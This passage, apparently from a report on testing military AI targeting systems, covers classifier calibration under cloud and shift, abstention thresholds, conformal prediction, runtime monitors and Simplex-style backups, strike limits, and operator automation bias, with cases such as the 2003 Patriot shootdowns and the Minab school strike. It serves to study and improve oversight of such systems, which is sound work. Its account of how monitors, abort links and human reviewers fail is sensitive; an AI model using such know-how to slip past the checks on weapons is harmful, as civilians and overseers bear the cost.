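| Average confidence | Vehicles | Labelled correctly | Gap |
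|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 198 (66%) | 9 points |
| 55% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by each group's share of the cases. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 5, or 6.2 percentage points. The classifier is overconfident in every group.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a program that gives every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and it gives a vehicle a 90 per cent chance of being one, or odds of 9 to 1. Where one in 100 is a launcher, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 11 times lower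 (1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9). The correct odds for the same image are then 9 to 11, or 45 per cent, but the classifier will still give 90 per cent.

A change in the images themselves can do more damage. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, with and without simulated cloud. On clear pictures the networks averaged 84 per cent accuracy, with calibration errors of about 4 points. Average accuracy fell to 34 per cent under moderately severe cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Some fall was inevitable, since nobody could do well through complete cloud cover, but the networks' confidence didn't fall with their accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. For comparison, the US Air Force model that was 90 per cent confident and 25 per cent right had a gap of 65 points.

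Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number chosen using a separate set of labelled images. If those images are all clear, the number doesn't account for cloud. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, networks trained on satellite or aerial images still had an average error of 40 points under moderately severe cloud after temperature scaling. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections help when images change slightly but can worsen calibration when they change a lot. Choosing the correction using a more varied set helps somewhat. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), adding a small number of images from outside the classifier's categories improved calibration under shift. An army should therefore check calibration separately in each cell of its test matrix,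 and treat the confidence figure as meaningless in cells it hasn't tested.

### Declining to answer

If a system is wrong more often when its confidence is low, it can make fewer errors by abstaining, or giving no answer, when its confidence is below a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured the trade-off between fewer errors and fewer answers for a small classifier that sorts 10,000 photographs into ten categories.

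| Share of images answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |

Excluding the tenth of the images that the classifier was least certain about removed 60 per cent of its errors. Excluding the least certain half still left eight errors in the other half.

Gogulapati also showed how to choose a threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. The method tests each candidate threshold on a separate set of labelled images. It counts the errors among the answers the threshold allows, then calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given that count. It picks the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping that rate below a set limit. With a limit of 5 per cent and 1,000 labelled images, the system answered 85 per cent of the test photographs and got 2 per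 cent of those answers wrong. With only 250 labelled images, it answered 71 per cent.

Abstention works only if the classifier's errors tend to have lower confidence than its correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that recalibration rarely changes how cases rank by confidence. If it lowers every 0.9 to 0.7 and every 0.8 to 0.6, the same cases still have the lowest confidence. A maker who reports better calibration therefore hasn't shown that the system abstains on the right cases.

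Gogulapati's ten categories were equally common, but launchers and civilian vehicles occur in unequal numbers. Where launchers are rare, testers should count errors only among the vehicles that the system marks for a strike. To show that at most 1 per cent of these marks are wrong, they again need 299 independent marks without an error. The marks must come from ordinary traffic, because staging extra launchers would raise the share of correct marks.

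Somebody also has to decide what happens after the system abstains. Software that supports an analyst can pass the image to the analyst. If it examines 10,000 vehicles a day and abstains on a tenth of them, reviewing those at 30 seconds each adds more than eight hours to the analyst's daily work. A circling munition can hold its fire and view the object again from another angle. If it still abstains, it can send the image to a person, and if nobody replies before its fuel runs low, it can return or disarm itself. If the system abstains on a launcher and there is no follow-up, testers should count that as a miss.

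*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general sequence for automated systems that breach a limit. The system first narrows the actions it may take, then switches to a cautious fallback, and needs a person's authorisation if the risk stays high. A weapon should need that authorisation from the first breach, though the proposed order may suit a warehouse, where early mistakes are recoverable. The paper's advice to log the state, the trigger and the action each time applies to weapons unchanged.

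Shifted images also make abstention less effective. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, refusing the tenth of images on which the network was least confident raised accuracy on clear pictures, but the gain shrank to nothing as the images got worse. Roughly one in ten degraded images changed the network's internal response more than usual and still received a wrong answer with over 90 per cent confidence, which is too high for any sensible confidence threshold to catch.

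### Ninety-nine examples and a 5 per cent target

With conformal prediction, the system returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the method limits how often the right label is missing from the set. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard procedure.

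Suppose engineers want the right label to be missing at most 5 per cent of the time, and have 99 labelled vehicles that played no part in training. For each vehicle they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. They sort the 99 scores and use the *k*th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* examples and an error target of *a*,

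*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up

This gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3 for each new vehicle. If the classifier gives "launcher" 0.9 and "lorry" 0.1, the set contains only "launcher". If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both, and a munition would not attack.

If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. Whenever it is, the correct label is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier's sets will often contain both labels, which makes them useless.

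The 5 per cent error rate is an average over all the sets of 99 vehicles that the engineers might have drawn. For about one set in 20, the true error rate will be above 9 per cent. Drawing more vehicles narrows this spread.

The guarantee also averages over every vehicle the system examines, not just those it acts on. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It returns "launcher" alone for 95 of the launchers and 495 of the civilian vehicles, and "civilian" alone for the rest. The right label is missing for 5 launchers and 495 civilian vehicles, exactly 5 per cent of the total, so the system meets its target. But a munition that struck whenever the set contained only "launcher" would strike 590 vehicles, and 84 per cent of them would be civilian.

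The same problem arises in medicine. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) criticise published work that accepts a diagnosis whenever the prediction set contains a single label. They note that with two labels and a 10 per cent error target, a system could meet the target by returning both labels for 90 per cent of patients and a single wrong label for the rest, so that every single-label diagnosis was wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same warning about any cases that users select for attention, and *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a version of the method whose guarantee does apply to selected cases. An army that wants to limit errors among its strikes needs that version, or a threshold chosen by Gogulapati's method.

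Standard conformal prediction is better suited to warnings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same ranking rule to decide when to issue safety alerts, so that they miss no more than a chosen share of dangers.

All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics, and the guarantee failed on images from two others. It also failed when only the proportions of healthy and diseased tissue changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that the standard method fell further below its 90 per cent target as researchers degraded the test photographs more heavily. Versions designed for such changes did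 better, but users must decide in advance how large a change to allow for, and allowing for a large one produces sets with many labels. An army that moves to a new front can also recalibrate if it can get correct labels there, which is usually harder than in a clinic.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

It would help if a system could at least detect when an image is unlike its training data and abstain. Researchers have proposed many detectors for this. Most use either the classifier's confidence or its features, the internal numbers it calculates from an image before choosing a label.

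*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither low confidence nor unusual features reliably show that an image comes from somewhere new. Low confidence means that the classifier doesn't clearly favour one of its labels over the others. Unusual features mean that the image differs from the training images in ways that the classifier learned to measure. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog, because its training didn't require it to measure what makes aeroplanes different.

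Their experiments support the argument. On average across 14 networks, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A feature-based detector added to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries did barely better than guessing when the unfamiliar images showed dogs.

The usual remedies also had problems. Making networks larger improved them only slowly. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images made it better at spotting many kinds of unfamiliar object, but cut its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar ones by over 10 per cent. Li and colleagues also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added "anything else" category. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly,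 a launcher classifier whose "anything else" category consisted of trees and sheds might not recognise a fire engine as unfamiliar.

Lehmann and colleagues agree that the networks' confidence could not reveal the cloud, and consider features a more promising signal. But in their own results, the features of networks trained on satellite and aerial images changed less under degradation than those of other networks, even though accuracy fell just as much. A detector that looks for changed features would therefore have less change to detect in the networks that an army might choose for overhead images.

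Li and colleagues' argument is most convincing for new kinds of object. An army can detect many other changes in conditions without relying on the classifier. A clock shows whether it is night, an altimeter shows whether the drone is too high, and a weather station can report fog. Engineers can check these readings against the written operating conditions and block the classifier's output whenever one is out of range. No such instrument detects a new pattern of netting, so testers still have to look for the failures it causes before the enemy finds them.

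### A simple controller over a complex one

Checking an instrument against a limit is a basic form of runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches a system in use and blocks, stops or overrides it when a limit is reached. Aircraft engineers have a more developed form called the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a complex primary controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally flies the aircraft. When a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. Whatever error the primary controller makes, the aircraft stays within the limit, provided that the other parts work and the switch happens in time.

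The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this design to a human pilot. Pilots who lose consciousness or their bearings can fly a working aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of deaths in F-16 fighters to such crashes. To prevent this, Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since 2014. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

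A simplified calculation shows what the monitor has to work out. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. If rolling the wings level takes 1.5 seconds, that costs 150 metres. A 5g pull leaves about 4g to bend the flight path once gravity has taken its share. The path is then part of a circle with a radius of

*v*² / 4*g* = 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres

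The aircraft loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, of height while levelling out from 30 degrees. It therefore needs 287 metres of height plus a safety margin, and the monitor must act before the aircraft drops below that total.

Too large a margin would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. Hobbs and Li report that the designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and set the system to act only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. In one study, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. (How people respond to warnings and interventions is a matter for tests with real operators.)

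The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that learned controllers can fly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that such controllers had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Pilots aboard could switch the controllers off but never needed to during the dogfights. The demonstration is impressive, but the sample is small. Even 21 flights without a takeover would rule out only a takeover rate above about 13 per cent per flight, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the testing. The case for letting an unproven controller fly therefore depends much more on the safeguards around it than on its flight record.

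*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes one such arrangement. A neural network outputs a manoeuvre, and a filter checks it against a geographic boundary and the risk of collision. The filter passes a safe manoeuvre unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. A safety pilot can take over at any time, and a separate mechanism hands the pilot control if the aircraft breaches its limits despite the filter.

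Engineers can even do without a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks during flight. In its case study of a group of F-16s, the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

### Why the ground is easier than a civilian

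A monitor for "do not hit a civilian" would have an even simpler backup than Auto GCAS, which has to fly a manoeuvre. In most cases the monitor could just withhold the strike, though determining when to do so is difficult.

Auto GCAS can calculate the danger from height, speed, angle and a map of the terrain. None of these depends on what the pilot believes, so a pilot's error doesn't affect the calculation. No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, so a monitor would have to infer it from images, which is the task the classifier may already have got wrong. The monitor would need a second learned classifier, which would make errors of its own and probably some of the same ones. Unlike terrain, people can also disguise themselves, and a civilian building can become a lawful target when armed forces use it.

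Engineers can still build monitors for simpler facts related to civilian status. A monitor can reject any aim point within 300 metres of a hospital on a map, or any vehicle that a laser measures as shorter than the shortest launcher. The length check would reliably protect cars but would not protect buses. The map check needs an accurate map, and an old one can miss a site like the school in Minab. Each such rule prevents some wrongful strikes, and engineers can test or prove that the monitor enforces it. Even combined, however, the rules do not guarantee that the system will not hit a civilian.

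A strike monitor would also need a different ranking of requirements. In Auto GCAS, not interfering with the pilot ranks above preventing collisions, which makes sense because the pilot is usually right and an unnecessary pull-up can be dangerous. A strike monitor with the same ranking would let doubtful strikes go ahead. Its designers should instead accept many needless refusals, except where holding fire is itself deadly, as in a ship's defence against incoming missiles.

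### Limits on area, time, targets and strikes

Limits on area and time reduce harm even when the classifier is wrong and nobody knows it, because the munition encounters fewer civilian vehicles. With 50 civilian vehicles an hour and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a ten-minute limit keeps the average number of wrongful strikes to about 0.08. But if the enemy or the weather has raised the false alarm rate to 20 per cent, the average over the same ten minutes is 1.7.

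If a weapon can strike only twice before a person reviews the results, it can make at most two wrongful strikes before that review, however badly its classifier fails. The limit has to cover the whole fleet, because a fault shared by 1,000 single-warhead munitions could cause 1,000 wrongful strikes even though each can strike only once. Releasing them in batches of ten and checking the results before each new release would stop such a fault early, provided someone can find out what they hit.

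Limits on target type are weaker when the classifier alone enforces them, because a munition restricted to launchers will still strike a bus that it has labelled a launcher. Requiring confirmation from a separate sensor makes the limits stronger. A weapon that must also detect a military radar signal from its target won't strike a bus that emits none, but it also won't strike any launcher that keeps its radar off.

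The power to abort is the last of these protections, and it depends on having enough time and a working radio link. Suppose a munition dives for 12 seconds. The video takes one second to reach the operator, the operator needs six seconds to notice a school bus and decide, and the command takes one second to reach the munition. The operator can then stop the strike only if the bus comes into view in the first four seconds. Testers should measure this interval with real crews and delays, and the commander should know it before launch.

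Jamming may cut the link altogether, as it often does in Ukraine. Engineers have to decide what the munition does when that happens. If it carries on, the operator can no longer abort the strike, but if it disarms itself, jamming becomes an easy defence against it. An army could reasonably let a munition carry on over a stretch of sea that the army has cleared of other ships. Over a road with civilian traffic, permission to strike should expire after a short time unless the operator renews it, even though this will waste some munitions.

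## Testing the operator and the system together

Armies often justify using an imperfect classifier on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, such as an operator who renews a munition's permission to strike or an analyst who approves a target on a screen. Testers can check this by measuring the reviewer's error rates, as they do the classifier's.

### What a reviewer adds

In the district described earlier, with 100 military and 9,900 civilian vehicles, the detector raised 95 correct flags and 99 false ones. An analyst who rejects 90 per cent of the false flags lets about 10 through, while one who rejects only 20 per cent lets about 79 through.

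How the analyst treats correct flags also matters, because someone who rejects every flag approves no false ones but also finds nothing. Suppose the first analyst accepts 95 per cent of the correct flags, or 90 of them. Then 90 per cent of the approved flags are correct, up from 49 per cent before the review. If the second analyst accepts 80 per cent of the correct flags, 76 correct and 79 false flags are approved, and the share that are correct is still 49 per cent, the same as if the analyst had rejected a fifth of the flags at random.

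Let *s* and *f* again be the shares of real targets and of non-targets that the detector flags. Let *c* be the share of correct flags that the analyst accepts, and *a* the share of false flags. Then

share of real targets that the pair approves = *s* × *c*

share of non-targets that the pair approves = *f* × *a*

An analyst's review multiplies the odds that an approved flag is correct by *c*/*a*, which is 9.5 for the first analyst and 1 for the second. If the ratio is below 1, the review makes the results worse.

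An analyst's *c* and *a* depend on which mistakes the detector makes and how much time the analyst has, so nobody can look them up. The same person may easily reject a flagged haystack but accept a bus under camouflage netting.

### Forty-five seconds a target

The 2024 Bloomberg report that gave Maven's accuracy figures also quoted a targeting officer who said they could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. These figures are one officer's estimate and don't measure how many approvals were correct. If Maven puts information on one screen that the officer used to collect from several, 45 seconds may allow as much scrutiny as two minutes did. But the officer may also be checking less, and only a count of errors could establish which is true.

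The number of targets has grown since then. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and warns that the military's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. But an army can process more targets without shortening each review if it adds reviewers. Reviewing 5,000 targets for two minutes each takes 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 45 seconds each, it takes eight people. An army could therefore return to two-minute reviews by adding 13 staff, far fewer than the 2,000 whose work Maven is said to replace.

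More time helps only if the reviewer is free to use it. Early reports about Lavender claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say this is probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a slower review under the same rules might have approved mostly the same targets.

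### Advice from a robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people defer to a robot's random advice. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

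When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and 67 per cent of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Accuracy can fall below half because a robot that contradicts someone who is usually right is usually wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference: people reversed their answer 65 per cent of the time when a machine displayed its answer in a text box, and 68 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid.

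These results are alarming, but the answers were unusually hard to check. The symbol was no longer visible, so participants could compare the robot's answer only with their memory, and they never learned whether an answer was right. They also had no military training. An analyst who can replay a video or ask for another image is in a better position, at least when there is time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could check the advice they received against the shape of the aircraft's wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, and then usually received advice. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which had either completed extensive testing or was still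 being tested, and it was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with a little background in AI followed the algorithm most readily, switching at an estimated peak rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching isn't always a mistake, though. In practice the participants were right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, so someone told that an algorithm had passed extensive tests had good reason to listen to it.

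Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate the risk because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

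The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been tested extensively, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. This is encouraging because it means people can learn to base their reliance on evidence. It also means a false claim about testing would mislead the cadets more.

In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Maven's user sees the box and the label first, and so has no earlier opinion to defend. The same advice may therefore lead to more over-reliance with Maven than it did in these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Either change takes time, and testers could measure whether the benefit justifies the delay.

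### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also trust a system too little. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Relying on the system would have saved the 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent, and conclude that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both groups. These percentages are probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count the unchanged answer as a rejection of the advice. Each cadet had five of the easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round included AI advice, so the 236 cadets should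 have had about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, which is about the number expected if it excluded none of them.

The published percentages can be roughly corrected by estimating how often people needed the advice. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 of 258. They were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If their first answers were as accurate here, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, and the cadets accepted roughly half of the corrections. By the same method, the public accepted only about a fifth. Under-reliance therefore seems to be common, but the cadets were probably also better than the public at avoiding it, which the published percentages do not show.

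In the district with 100 military vehicles, an analyst who accepted only half of the detector's 95 correct flags would reduce the number found to about 48. A buyer who relied on the detector's 95 per cent rate would therefore expect about twice as many vehicles to be found.

Asking officers how much they trust AI is much cheaper than running such experiments, but a survey measures only trust, which Lee and See distinguish from reliance. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. West Point's cadets had similarly mixed views. They were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, and on balance they doubted that it was more accurate than people. But in the comparison with the public, a person's attitude to AI did not significantly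 predict whether that person would follow wrong advice.

An adviser can still influence people after months of working together. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. Still, an army that lets software present the case for a strike should probably have it present the case against at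 the same time.

A person working with an AI system can do better than the person alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test in which people checked whether debt cases met a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant, their average accuracy rose by 6 per cent, and they spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. On one requirement, the balance of the debt, accuracy rose from 86 to 95 per cent. These reviewers could look up the answer in the case documents, but a targeting analyst often has nothing comparable. In two cases where people approved wrongful strikes, the outcome depended on what they were able to check.

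### The Patriot crews of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by programmed rules, and can fire automatically or on its crew's command. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. In April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

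Britain's defence ministry investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's transponder, which identifies it as friendly, did not reply when queried, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic.

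The crew was fully involved in the decision but had little independent evidence. A missile would send no transponder signal, but neither would a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The investigators found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had not been trained to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

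In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This may suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system rarely misclassified aircraft, it was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because established practice favoured the automatic settings.

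A fairly simple exercise might have exposed the problem. Testers could have flown a friendly aircraft, with its transponder off, towards a battery that had a real crew but no live missiles, and recorded whether the crew held its fire. Running the exercise with and without the communications link would have shown how much its absence mattered.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

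Some of the facts don't depend on anonymous officials. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring military base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though its report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

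Most of what is known about the targeting comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon has not published that inquiry, although the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

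According to the officials, the error began in the military's main database of potential targets, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

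The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If that is right, their age can't be the whole explanation, because the pitch and play markings were already there in 2018. Either the images weren't sharp enough, or nobody looked at them with the possibility of a school in mind.

The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its target list, so the wrong label may have raised the school's priority as well as making it a target. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, but much of the work took minutes with Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

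Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or any flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. Both accounts can be true, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. The company and the users then each leave it to the other to check the intelligence, so nobody does.

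The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Five independent reviewers who each miss a fifth of all errors would together miss one in 3,125 (0.2⁵). But if all five rely on the same database entry, they may miss every error in it, and adding a sixth reviewer relying on the same entry wouldn't help.

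Two other checks might have brought in outside evidence. The first was a review by the Pentagon teams that assessed the risk to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of them, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to the officials, no member of the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school. The second was target vetting, an optional procedure that examines the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder notes that nobody has established whether it took place.

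Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, puts the responsibility on people. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military had let targeting decline as a profession for two decades. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 supports his view. It involved no machine learning and happened partly because military databases still had the embassy at its old address.

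On the public evidence, Shanahan is right about where the error came from. No report shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a base, and people working at an ordinary pace had failed to correct the entry for years before Maven processed it. But that doesn't show that the military used Maven properly. If the officials are right, staff relied on the software as a safeguard, which it was never meant to be, in a week when they had less time than usual to notice the error. The unpublished inquiry may change these conclusions, particularly if it establishes what Maven displayed and who looked at it.

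After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the work. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies, which is useful, but the number it has missed matters just as much. Staff may also now rely on it as they relied on a check they wrongly assumed existed.

### Planting errors

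Testers could have discovered the mistaken belief about Maven before the war by including in an exercise's target list a school that an outdated entry recorded as a military site, and checking whether anyone rejected it. The same method works for any system that people are supposed to supervise.

Testers should first ask the operators what they think the system checks, and compare their answers with its specification. An operator who believes the software checks for old records probably won't check for them. Testers should recruit these operators from the units that will use the system, and give them the normal training and screens.

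Next, the testers assemble cases whose right answers they know from an outside source. Some of the planted errors should be false flags that the detector has actually produced, because these look more plausible than random ones. Others should be cases like Minab, where the image, the label and the record are consistent but out of date. The set also needs real targets that the detector has failed to mark. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure how often people overlook a target because the machine hasn't flagged it, and for a system like Maven this may be the more common error.

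Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If half of the flags in a test are wrong, operators will soon become suspicious, and the operator and system together will seem more reliable than they are. But realistic error rates make testing slow. If 2 per cent of flags are wrong and an operator reviews 240 a day, the operator will see an average of 4.8 errors a day, so collecting 100 takes 21 working days.

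A hundred planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate of about 80 per cent to within 8 points, if the results are independent. Results from the same operator usually aren't independent, because a trusting person tends to miss several errors. If five operators each review 20 errors, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which widens the margin to 13 points. If 50 operators each review two errors, the margin stays at about 8 points. Testers should therefore prefer many operators to long sessions, except when studying fatigue.

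They also need to vary the workload while keeping everything else the same. The table gives invented results for the district with 100 military and 9,900 civilian vehicles.

| Flags reviewed per hour | False flags accepted | Correct flags rejected | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 60 | 30% | 6% | 89 | 30 | 75% |
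| 80 | 50% | 10% | 86 | 50 | 63% |

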